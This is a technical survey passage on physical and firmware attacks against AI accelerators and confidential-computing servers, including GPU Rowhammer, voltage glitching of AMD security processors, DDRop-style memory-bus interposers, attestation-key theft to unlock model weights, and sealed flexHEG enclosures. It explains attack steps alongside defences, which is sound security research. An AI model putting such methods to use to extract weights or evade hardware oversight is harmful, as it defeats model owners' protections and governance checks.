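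Three of the GPUHammer researchers and a new colleague showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that ECC is not a sufficient defense, though it had looked like one in August 2025. Their method opens memory rows far more intensely. On the A6000 with ECC off, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. An A5000 had the most flips of the four cards tested, at about 378,000 per gigabyte. Some flips fell close enough together to defeat ECC. In four banks on each card, the team found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks.

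With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. The team estimates that in a cloud, where a reset takes about 20 minutes, the machine would be out of service for 5.5 hours a day.

The researchers also took control of the host computer with ECC on. In one version, they used a triple flip that the hardware miscorrected. In another, they used double flips. The card detected these but took about 10 milliseconds to act, which gave the attacker's program time to use the corrupted data. This version worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

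No published Rowhammer attack has yet worked on HBM, the memory that data-centre accelerators use. GPUHammer reported no flips on NVIDIA's A100, and GPUThor reported none on the HBM cards it tested. HBM chips can correct single errors internally, so flips may occur without being seen. Earlier laboratory tests did produce flips in HBM2 after a row was opened about 20,000 times, so HBM isn't immune. Rowhammer attacks on GPUs improved by a factor of thousands in little more than a year, so the lack of a published attack on HBM is weak evidence that it is safe.

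Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often each row opens and refreshes its neighbours in time. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors or in the number of memory rows the card retires. However, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card doesn't retire a row if it fails to detect a triple flip there.

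### Disturbing the arithmetic

Error-correcting memory doesn't catch errors the chip makes when multiplying correct weights. In *Imperceptible Misclassification Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator by Glitch Injection* (2020), Liu, Chang and colleagues disturbed the clock of an accelerator built in a Xilinx FPGA. Shortening a clock cycle makes a register store a value before the circuits have finished calculating it.

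Researchers tested nine image-recognition networks. With no knowledge of the network, they made eight of the nine misclassify more than 98% of images by glitching 10% of the calculation's clock cycles. When they knew the network and its inputs, they made ResNet50 misclassify every test image by glitching at most 1.7% of cycles. The stored weights stayed correct, so comparing them with the originals afterwards would not reveal the attack.

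A data-centre GPU would be a harder target because it runs thousands of operations at once, in an order that can vary, which makes it harder to predict which ones a glitch will hit. It also generates its fast clocks internally, so an attacker would be more likely to disturb the supply voltage than the clock.

### Glitching AMD's security processors

The best-documented voltage glitches on data-centre hardware concern AMD's processors, which each contain a security processor that starts before the main cores. The security processor first loads AMD's public key and compares it with a stored hash, a short value calculated from the genuine key. It then uses the key to check its own firmware, followed by further programs (Buhren, 2021, *One Glitch to Rule them All*, Black Hat slides). If a glitch makes it accept a different key, whoever holds the matching private key can sign the firmware and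 programs it will accept.

Most glitches do nothing useful for the attacker. The chip may crash, lock itself or correctly reject the key. But an attacker can automate the attempts and needs only one to succeed.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that the attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations that then supported SEV. SEV is AMD's system for encrypting a cloud customer's memory so that the cloud operator can't read it. The team, from the Technical University of Berlin, ran its own firmware on the security processor, which let it decrypt customers' memory. It also extracted the keys that the processor uses for attestation.

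AMD replied that the attack had little real-world significance because it requires physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. The researchers disagreed because the attacker needs access to some AMD server, but not to the victim's. With keys from one AMD processor, an attacker can impersonate a trustworthy server and receive a customer's workload from a machine elsewhere.

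In 2023 researchers at the same university glitched the security processor to attack the firmware TPM, a software version of the Trusted Platform Module. They extracted a secret unique to each chip, which let them decrypt the module's contents and defeat disk encryption that relied on it. Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* reports that the parts cost about $200 and the attack takes several hours. AMD rated the problem high severity in its bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*.

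A third result followed in August 2025, on a Zen 4 desktop processor, the Ryzen 8600G. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model, according to the summary of its bulletin in Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025). AMD published a second bulletin the same day about glitches aimed at a customer's protected workload on an older server processor, the EPYC 7272. Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025) reports that AMD expects integrity checks inside newer EPYC processors to make such attacks harder.

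The same method worked on security processors from four generations of AMD chips. These results are a good reason to test an accelerator's security processor before relying on attestation or a licence check, although they don't show that the processor has the same weakness.

An enclosure has to include the voltage regulators and their control lines, unless the chip can detect a bad supply itself. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes earlier attacks on Intel processors in which researchers connected wires to the bus between the processor and its voltage regulator. They sent their own commands over this bus to lower the voltage and extracted keys from SGX, Intel's protected environment. A shield around the processor package would have left that bus exposed.

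### Repeating calculations and signing weights

A chip can detect many temporary faults by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. Doing this for an entire large model roughly doubles the computation. Running a third copy triples it, but lets the chip take a majority vote and continue. A signature check at startup is short enough to repeat several times, with random delays that make the second glitch harder to time.

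Running two copies of a computation side by side is faster than running them one after the other, but a drop in a shared power supply can disturb both copies in the same way. Neither method detects a wrong weight in memory, because both copies read the same wrong value.

Signing a model's weights makes changes to them detectable. The developer calculates a hash of the model file and signs it. Before running the model, the accelerator or the host recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so the check fails.

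This protects the weights until they are in memory. The machine won't detect a bit that flips an hour later unless it repeats the check. For the 192 GB accelerator in the earlier example, reading all the weights takes at least 24 milliseconds. A check once a minute would use 0.024 ÷ 60, or 0.04%, of the memory bandwidth, though calculating the hash at that speed would also need fast dedicated circuits. Even then, an attacker could change a weight just after one check and restore it before the next. The check also has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, which is another reason faults in the security processor are serious.

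### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which designers can check much more cheaply than by repeating it. Suppose the accelerator has to calculate

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

Before doing so, it adds up the columns of the first matrix to get (4, 6). Multiplying this row by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which should be the column sums of the answer. It then adds up the rows of the second matrix to get (11, 15). Multiplying the first matrix by this column gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which should be the row sums of the answer.

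Now suppose a single flipped bit turns the 50 into 18.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 18 | 61 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 40 | | |
| Expected | 62 | 72 | | |

The second row and the second column both fail, so the error is where they cross. Both sums are 32 too small, so the accelerator can add 32 to the 18 and recover the 50 without repeating the multiplication.

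The check adds proportionally less work as matrices grow. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n^3 multiplications, while computing the expected sums takes 2n^2. For n = 4,096, that is about 0.05% more multiplications. The total overhead is higher because the chip also has to do the additions and may have to move more data.

A checksum can also catch a corrupted weight if the machine computes the checksum before the fault occurs. Suppose the second matrix holds the weights, and a fault changes its 8 to 24 after loading. The product becomes [[19, 54], [43, 114]], with row sums of 73 and 157. If the machine calculates the expected row sums from the corrupted weights, they will also be 73 and 157, and the check will miss the error. If it uses the weights' row sums, (11, 15), stored when it loaded the model, the expected values will still be 41 and 93, and both rows will fail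 the check.

Real weights are floating-point numbers, and an accelerator rounds each result, so the sums don't match exactly and the check must allow a small difference. It still easily detects a flip in the top exponent bit. A flip in a low mantissa bit can fall within that allowance and go undetected, but the GPUHammer results suggest that such flips do little harm.

An attacker who can place several errors at will can defeat plain sums. Adding 1 to the 19 and the 50 and subtracting 1 from the 22 and the 43 leaves every row and column sum unchanged. The accelerator can prevent this by multiplying the entries by secret random numbers before adding them, so the attacker can't tell which errors would cancel. Operations between the matrix products, such as those that turn scores into probabilities, need a separate check. They are a small part of the work, so the chip can repeat them.

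### Sensors for voltage, clock, light and temperature

Logical checks test for the effects of a fault, and sensors monitor for the disturbance that causes it. That disturbance can be in the chip's temperature, clock, supply voltage or electromagnetic surroundings, according to SecurityWeek's *Voltage Glitching Attack on AMD Chips Poses Risk to Cloud Environments*.

A single circuit can monitor both voltage and clock timing. At each clock tick, it sends a signal into a long chain of identical gates and records how far the signal has travelled by the next tick. Suppose the signal normally passes 60 gates. If the voltage drops, the gates slow down and the signal may pass only 50. If an attacker shortens the time between ticks, the signal also passes fewer gates. An electromagnetic pulse can disturb one corner of a die without affecting the rest, so a large chip needs many of these detectors.

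The threshold for a voltage glitch detector is hard to choose on an accelerator because the supply voltage varies a lot in normal use. A chip that draws 1 kW at 0.8 volts takes 1,250 amperes. If the supply path has a resistance of 20 micro-ohms, a sudden 1,000-ampere rise in current lowers the voltage by 0.02 volts, or 2.5%. A detector that tripped at a 2% drop would raise a false alarm whenever a large job started. One that tripped at 10% would miss smaller glitches, so the designer would have to ensure that the circuits still worked correctly during a 9% drop.

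Light sensors are small photodiodes on the die that can detect when someone has opened the package in a lit room or when a laser is striking nearby. A focused laser spot is only about a micrometre wide, though, so it can hit one transistor without triggering a sensor some distance away. Temperature sensors respond more slowly, but they only have to catch slow attacks, such as chilling a chip to preserve the data in its memory or heating it until its circuits become unreliable.

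A device can respond less severely to a suspected fault than to a broken mesh, as the IBM 4758 sometimes did. If a voltage sensor trips once, the accelerator can discard the current result and recalculate it. Repeated alarms, or a single alarm during a signature check, are stronger evidence of an attack and could justify erasing the keys.

### Why the alarm needs a backup

A fault can also affect the circuit that responds to an attack. If that circuit stores the alarm as a single bit, with 0 for "safe" and 1 for "tampered", an attacker can cancel the alarm by flipping that bit. A safer design uses a longer code in which only one pattern means "safe". With 32 bits, a random disturbance has about one chance in four billion of producing that pattern. The pattern should mix zeros and ones, because a glitch may set all the bits to the same value.

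A longer code doesn't help if the circuit stops working. In the attack on AMD's 7-series chips, a rapid voltage drop froze the logic that should have cleared the keys. Designers can guard against this by treating a missing signal as an alarm, as Immler and colleagues did with the heartbeat signals in their cover. The circuit that monitors the heartbeat needs its own power supply, or the same voltage drop will stop it too.

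Adding a second detector of a different type makes an attack harder to hide but increases false alarms. In the earlier example of a 10,000-accelerator cluster, a second detector that could trigger erasure by itself would raise false alarms from two or three a day to five or six. With three detectors, the designer can require two to agree. One faulty detector then can't erase the keys, and an attacker has to suppress two to prevent erasure.

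### Changing weights through the management hardware

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker can rewrite a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform without causing an electrical fault, by using hardware that data centres use to run their servers. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than before. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

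The attacker needs network access to either the data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps run the data centre, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change the machine's memory, including the model's weights. The attack takes less than a minute, and the model's user sees nothing unusual.

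The attack works only if certain security settings are off. NVIDIA told CNN that it had "reviewed the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such protections depend on how owners configure and use them. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attack fundamentally the same as other direct-memory-access attacks. These views are compatible with NVIDIA's reply, because a well-known kind of attack can still succeed on a badly configured server. CNN didn't report how common the vulnerable settings are.

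Gaining access to a BMC may not be hard. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits.

A sealed case around the whole server, including the DPU and the BMC, wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker's commands arrive over a network connection that the server needs. Signing the model file wouldn't stop it either, since the attack changes the weights after they are loaded. Repeatedly checking the weights in memory could detect the change, provided the attacker can't also alter the program that does the checking.

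### What a shield, a sensor and a logical check each stop

In the table, a shield is an enclosure, mesh or protection die, and a sensor measures voltage, clock, light or temperature. Logical checks include access controls and checks on data and results. The table leaves out attacks on the memory bus, such as DDRop, because the defence against them depends on how the server protects its memory traffic.

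| Attack | Shield | Sensor | Logical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a data line with a probe | Yes, if it covers the route to the line | Rarely | No, because no data changes |
| Laser fault through the back of the die | Yes, if it covers the back | Only if the light reaches a sensor | Often, through checksums or repetition |
| Voltage glitch at startup | Only if it encloses the regulators and supply lines | Yes, unless the glitch also stops the sensor | Often, through repeated signature checks |
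| Clock or voltage glitch during a calculation | Only if it encloses the source of the clock or supply | Usually | Usually, through checksums or repetition |
| Chilling the memory before cutting power | Only if the attacker has to open it first | Yes | No, but encrypted memory makes the data useless |
| Altering the model file before loading | No | No | Yes, through signed weights |
| Rowhammer program | No | No | Mostly, through error correction, but some multiple flips get through |
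| Rewriting weights through a DPU or BMC | No | No | Yes, through access controls if the owner enables them |

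## Memory-bus attacks on confidential-computing servers

Confidential computing lets a company run a program on someone else's server without trusting the server's operators. An AI company might use it to run a valuable model in a rented data centre or on a customer's premises. The processor encrypts the server's memory and restricts access to it, so an administrator who controls the operating system should see only encrypted data.

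The weak point of confidential-computing servers is the memory bus, the wires that connect the processor to its memory modules. In 2025 and 2026 researchers published four attacks that use a memory-bus interposer, a small board that sits between a module and its socket and can read or alter the signals. None of the attacks tampers with the processor, so a shield over the die, like the one on AMD's Versal TR, would not stop them.

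### How a model reaches a protected server

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read everything they contain. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by having the processor encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. The processor also stops the hypervisor from changing that memory. Intel's SGX works similarly but protects a single program, called an enclave.

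A large model also needs a GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, software in the protected virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU before sending it the encrypted weights.

The model's owner wants evidence of all this before releasing the weights. When the virtual machine starts, the system calculates a hash, called the launch measurement, of the machine's initial contents. It puts the measurement in an attestation report and signs it with a private key. The manufacturer's certificates show that this key belongs to a genuine processor. The owner checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the approved software, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

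Anyone who copies the signing key can produce valid attestation reports for a machine that has no protection. AMD's security processor signs reports inside the chip. On Intel's systems, the program that signs them runs in an enclave, so its key passes through the encrypted memory, where an attack on the bus may reach it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose a virtual machine stores the number 5 in a block of memory and later replaces it with 7. Memory protection gives confidentiality if someone watching the bus can't learn either number. It gives integrity if the processor detects that someone has altered the stored data. It gives freshness if the processor also detects that someone has put back the old, correctly encrypted 5.

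A processor can detect altered memory by storing an authentication code beside each block. It calculates the code from a secret key, the block's address and its contents, so an attacker who alters the block can't work out the matching code. But the attacker can record a block and its code, then restore both after the program has written new data to that address. The check still passes because the old code matches the old data.

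Freshness requires a record that the attacker can't reset. The processor can count the writes to each block and include the count in the code. The counters for a large memory wouldn't fit on the die, so the processor has to keep them in the same exposed memory and protect them with further counters, which need protection in turn. This produces a tree of counters with only its root on the die.

The tree needs more levels and more storage as memory grows. Suppose memory consists of 64-byte blocks and each block of counters covers eight blocks below it. A 128 MB region has 2^21 blocks, so the tree needs seven levels, since 8^7 = 2^21. A terabyte has 2^34 blocks and needs twelve levels, and a single read may require checks at many of them. The counters take up 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7 as much space as the data, or about 146 GB for a terabyte.

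Intel's original SGX used such a tree for a small protected region. TDX, SEV-SNP and the later server version of SGX have to cover far more memory, and they do not guarantee freshness (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026, *DDRop*).

TDX and SEV-SNP only partly protect the integrity of memory. TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that stores authentication codes. In TDX's default mode, logical integrity, and in SEV-SNP, the processor relies on records of who owns each piece of memory. Those records stop unauthorised software, because its requests have to go through the processor, but a device on the memory bus bypasses them.

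### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM followed an attack called BadRAM, in which researchers altered the small chip that describes a memory module to the computer. The false description made the processor use two addresses for the same memory cell, so an attacker could reach protected data through an address that the processor treated as unprotected. The equipment cost less than $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

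Battering RAM (2025) creates the duplicates after that check has finished. Its interposer board costs under $50, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The board passes signals normally during startup, then on command connects two address lines to ground, so the module reads both as zero. For example, grounding the first line of a four-line address makes 1011 and 0011 both arrive as 0011. The attacker can use the duplicate address to copy encrypted data and put it back later, which breaks integrity and freshness.

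On SGX, the researchers could read and write any enclave's memory in plaintext. Server versions of SGX encrypt all enclaves with one key, so the processor will decrypt a victim's data for the attacker's enclave. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each virtual machine its own key, but the researchers could still falsify SEV-SNP's attestation.

SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs only brief physical access to the machine but must also control its software. The interposer works only with DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. The researchers expected that a more advanced board could attack DDR5, because the makers had not fixed the underlying weakness.

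WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. The attack costs about $1,000 and breaks the confidentiality of SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4. It exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a block can hold only a few values, an eavesdropper can learn which ciphertext stands for which value.

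A dictionary is enough to steal a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature requires a new secret number k. The signing program works through k in small pieces, and each piece has few possible values, so the attacker can look them up. The signature contains two public numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k (modulo n),

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Someone who knows k can rearrange this to get

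d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (modulo n).

With the toy values n = 23, h = 10, r = 5, s = 15 and k = 3, the private key is (45 − 10) ÷ 5 = 7. Real values have about 77 digits, but the calculation is just as easy. With Intel's attestation key, the WireTap team could sign reports that a customer can't distinguish from a genuine enclave's.

### TEE.fail and NVIDIA's GPUs

Four weeks after Battering RAM, the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for systems such as TDX and SEV-SNP.

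The team soldered its interposer to a memory module and spent less than $1,000 on parts, SecurityWeek reports. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team saved money by buying outdated signal recorders second-hand, but had to slow the memory down to suit them, which an alert owner might notice.

*TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors as the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. The attack also worked on AMD processors with Ciphertext Hiding switched on, a feature that prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop a device from reading the bus directly. The researchers extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose code is designed not to reveal secrets through its timing.

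TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing without attacking the GPU. A GPU's signed report shows that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode, but not that the software communicating with it is trustworthy. The customer relies on the processor's attestation for that, so trust in the whole arrangement depends on the protected virtual machine.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign a false report that the approved virtual machine is running, when the customer is connected to an ordinary program. That program can forward a genuine report from a real GPU. The customer sees two valid signatures and sends the weights or private prompts to a machine with no protection. Encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU can't help, because the attacker receives the data before it reaches that link.

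### Dropping writes to DDR5

DDRop, a board that researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, avoids the drawbacks of the earlier devices. Its parts cost $159, excluding assembly and development, and it runs at DDR5's normal speed. An attacker can install it in minutes. After that single visit, the attacker works entirely through software, with control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware.

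DDR5's new command format makes Battering RAM's duplicate addresses impractical, so DDRop instead makes the memory module discard selected writes. The module checks each command for transmission errors. The interposer deliberately introduces an error into a write command, then blocks the module's warning. The module discards the write, and the processor continues as if it had succeeded. Without a freshness check, the processor accepts the old data, which is still in place and decrypts correctly. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), no earlier attack had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

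De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop on TDX against page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical locations in memory. Intel's trusted firmware controls these tables and fills each new one with empty entries. If the attack drops those writes, the table keeps whatever data the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any location in the server's memory.

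The attacker's next step depends on the integrity mode. In the default mode, the attacker can overwrite the control data of another customer's virtual machine. The two machines use different keys, so the attacker's data decrypts to random noise under the victim's key. One bit in the control data determines whether the hypervisor may read the machine's memory for debugging, and random noise sets it half the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. The attacker can then copy the victim's memory and restore the original control data, and the victim's attestation stays the same throughout.

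Cryptographic integrity prevents this, because data written under the wrong key fails the authentication check. It doesn't prevent an attack on attestation that uses only the attacker's own virtual machine, because that machine's control data and page tables share a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaces its launch measurement with that of an approved workload. Intel's system then signs a report containing the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the signing key. A customer who had turned on cryptographic integrity would still send the weights to the backdoored machine.

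DDRop affects AMD's processors less than Intel's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. It can interfere with protected virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers claim to have forged attestation only on Intel's TDX. This is only weak evidence that AMD's design is safer in general, because Battering RAM had already falsified AMD's attestation on DDR4.

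### Whose job it is to stop physical attacks

AMD declined to fix either of the 2025 attacks that affected it, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Its responses, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) respectively, place physical attacks outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. Intel also said that WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail were outside its threat model, and both companies said the same of DDRop. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threat model for its confidential GPUs.

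The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, which owns the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could install an interposer, including technicians and contractors with access to the racks. Someone could also add one to a module during shipping, or a government could compel the provider to cooperate.

The makers' position is consistent with their published documents, which exclude these attacks and so don't promise protection against them. But a customer who chooses confidential computing because it distrusts the provider gets less protection than the name suggests, since it covers only the provider's software and staff who never open the server. The exclusion is harder to defend now that an attack needs $159 of equipment, rather than the $170,000 it once seemed to need.

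In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD placed the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model but issued new firmware for four series of EPYC server processors as "defense-in-depth", releasing the first update in November 2025. AMD probably treated this flaw differently from DDRop because new firmware could fix it. SC Media notes that no simple software patch will stop DDRop, because the weakness is in the hardware.

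### What a sealed server would add

All four interposer attacks require physical access to the memory modules. A sealed server that erased its keys when opened should therefore block them, provided its sensors worked and the modules were genuine when the manufacturer closed the case. If someone added an interposer during shipping, before the case was closed, it would be sealed inside.

Moving the memory into the processor's package would also remove the socket where the interposer sits, but a server may need terabytes of ordinary memory, and the HBM in the earlier example holds only 192 GB.

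An enclosure does not stop attacks through software, just as it does not stop Eclypsium's attack through the management hardware. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed a software attack called Fabricked, described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD processors have an internal network that routes memory traffic, and the motherboard's firmware helps configure it. A malicious provider can change that firmware so that the network discards the security processor's writes while that processor sets up the table of memory ownership. SEV-SNP then reports that it has started correctly, but the hypervisor can read protected memory and forge attestation. The attack worked every time. AMD has issued firmware updates for it.

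A related attack, *Mior* (2026), redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, with similar results.

| Attack | Sealed server | Memory in the package | New firmware | Change to memory encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Yes | Yes | No, because it acts after the startup check | Add freshness |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Yes | Yes | No, because they only listen | Make the ciphertext change with every write |
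| DDRop | Yes | Yes | No | Add freshness |
| Fabricked | No | No | Yes | Doesn't address the cause |

The changes in the last column would work even if an attacker had unlimited access to the bus. The processor could vary the ciphertext by including a write counter in the encryption. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up 12.5% more memory, and an attacker who could restore old counters could make the processor produce the same ciphertext again, so this fix also needs freshness protection against active attacks. Software can also avoid writing secrets in recognisable patterns, as the TEE.fail researchers recommend, but this is likely to be slow.

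Designers may be able to provide freshness without a full tree of counters. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a low-overhead way to protect the interface between the processor and the memory. If both ends share a key and number their messages, the processor can detect that a write never arrived. Intel and AMD couldn't add this to servers already in use, because it requires new hardware.

### Releasing weights to a stolen key

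In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for sending model weights to hardware that the model's builder doesn't own. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the builder has signed. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the purpose is to protect "the model from the customer".

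A program called a key broker decides whether to release the weights. It sends the machine a challenge, a random value that works only once. The machine returns an attestation report containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a public key for receiving secrets. If the builder's conditions require it, the GPU adds its own attestation. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure they haven't been revoked and confirms the challenge is the one it sent. It then encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

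An attacker who has used a bus interposer to extract a processor's attestation key can unlock the weights on an ordinary computer. The attacker creates a new pair of encryption keys and requests a challenge from the broker. The attacker then writes a report that contains the challenge, the measurement of the approved software and the new public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The broker accepts the report because the certificates are genuine and unrevoked and the challenge is fresh, so it sends the attacker the decryption key for the weights.

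The broker can't detect the theft by examining the signature. It verifies a signature using only the report, the signature and the public key, and a signature made with a copied key passes the same check as one made with the original. The broker could look for indirect signs, such as one processor's key appearing in two places at once. If the builder learns of the theft, it can revoke the key and refuse further requests, but it can't recover weights the attacker has already copied.

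The standard's purpose makes this problem worse. A cloud provider's technician may have a few minutes alone with a server, but a customer who runs the model on its own premises can keep the server open on a bench for months. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of access from their threat models. OPAQUE acknowledges the physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved them.

Its tests cover other questions. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A builder whose system passes them knows that the protocol's logic works but still has to test the actual hardware.

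Sealing one server wouldn't solve the problem if the broker accepts any genuine processor of the same model, because an attacker could buy another server, extract its key and use that. The builder would have to restrict release to a list of individual processors that it knew were in sealed servers. It could also require a second signature from a key held by the enclosure, which would erase the key when someone opened it. An attacker with only the processor's key would then fail the check, and so would the sealed server once someone had opened it.

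## The flexHEG proposal to seal data-centre accelerators

A key held by a server's enclosure is useful only if someone can build such an enclosure around a working AI server. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a detailed plan for building one, based on a concept by the researcher David Dalrymple. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set out an early version. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then commissioned a three-part study, which appeared in April 2025.

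A government may agree to limit its AI development only if it can check that its rivals do the same, but no government wants foreign inspectors to study its models. To address this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, which would put a small trusted computer beside each accelerator. That computer would check how the owner uses the accelerator and report only whether the owner has kept to the agreed rule.

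### The guarantee processor

The small computer, or guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass between them, as well as parts of the accelerator's memory. It signs statements about the work, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", and can block work that breaks a rule. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties. If the owner stopped installing updates, the processor could stop the accelerator after a set period, such as three months.

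The guarantee processors keep a separate operation count for each accelerator that contributed to a result, because a single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 MB.

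An owner could defeat the count by resetting it, feeding the processor false readings or wiring around it. To prevent this, the enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. When it detects tampering, it erases the keys used to sign the statements and can also permanently disable the accelerator.

### When the owner is the attacker

Unlike the banks that bought the IBM 4758, which wanted its protection to work, the owner of a flexHEG accelerator may want to remove the protection and has years to attack it.

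*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes several kinds of owner who might tamper with their own accelerators. A company evading domestic rules would have to limit the secret to a few employees, because any of them might report it. It could tamper with a handful of accelerators and claim to have lost them. The study compares such a scheme to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. A state that secretly broke a treaty could employ hundreds of specialists. A state that broke it openly could employ thousands and wouldn't need to hide the damage.

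Tamper evidence is enough to support a claim about past use, since an owner who breaks the enclosure can no longer prove the claim. For a promise about future use, the tamper response has to disable the accelerator before the owner can run it without the guarantee processor. Otherwise, the owner might break the enclosure openly and keep computing.

FlexHEG also has to be open source, because a state is unlikely to install a sealed computer that a rival helped to design unless it can examine the plans. Those plans would help the state prepare an attack, whereas IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their enclosures detect an intrusion. If the state took part in the design work, it could also introduce a subtle weakness, such as a vulnerability to one type of laser.

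Owners also have reason to distrust the tamper response, because a rival who could trigger it remotely could destroy a data centre. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose keeping the sensors and the response circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message could trigger the response.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure could surround a single chip, its circuit board, a tray of several accelerators or a whole rack. NVIDIA's NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, with two GPUs on each board and two boards in each tray.

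The need for repairs is a reason to keep the enclosure small. Ideally nobody would open it after sealing, but then a failed part could not be replaced. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 were unexpected, about 363 came from hardware, or 0.15 per GPU per year. The table applies that rate to the NVL72.

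| Boundary | GPUs inside | Hardware interruptions a year | What the attacker has to open | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.15 | A very small target, probably with an ion beam | Slowest, because the chip maker has to change the product |
| Board | 2 | 0.3 | A close-fitting case | Slow, because the case has to fit each board design |
| Tray | 4 | 0.6 | One case for four GPUs | Faster, because trays have standard dimensions |
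| Rack | 72 | 11 | One large case for 72 GPUs | Fastest |

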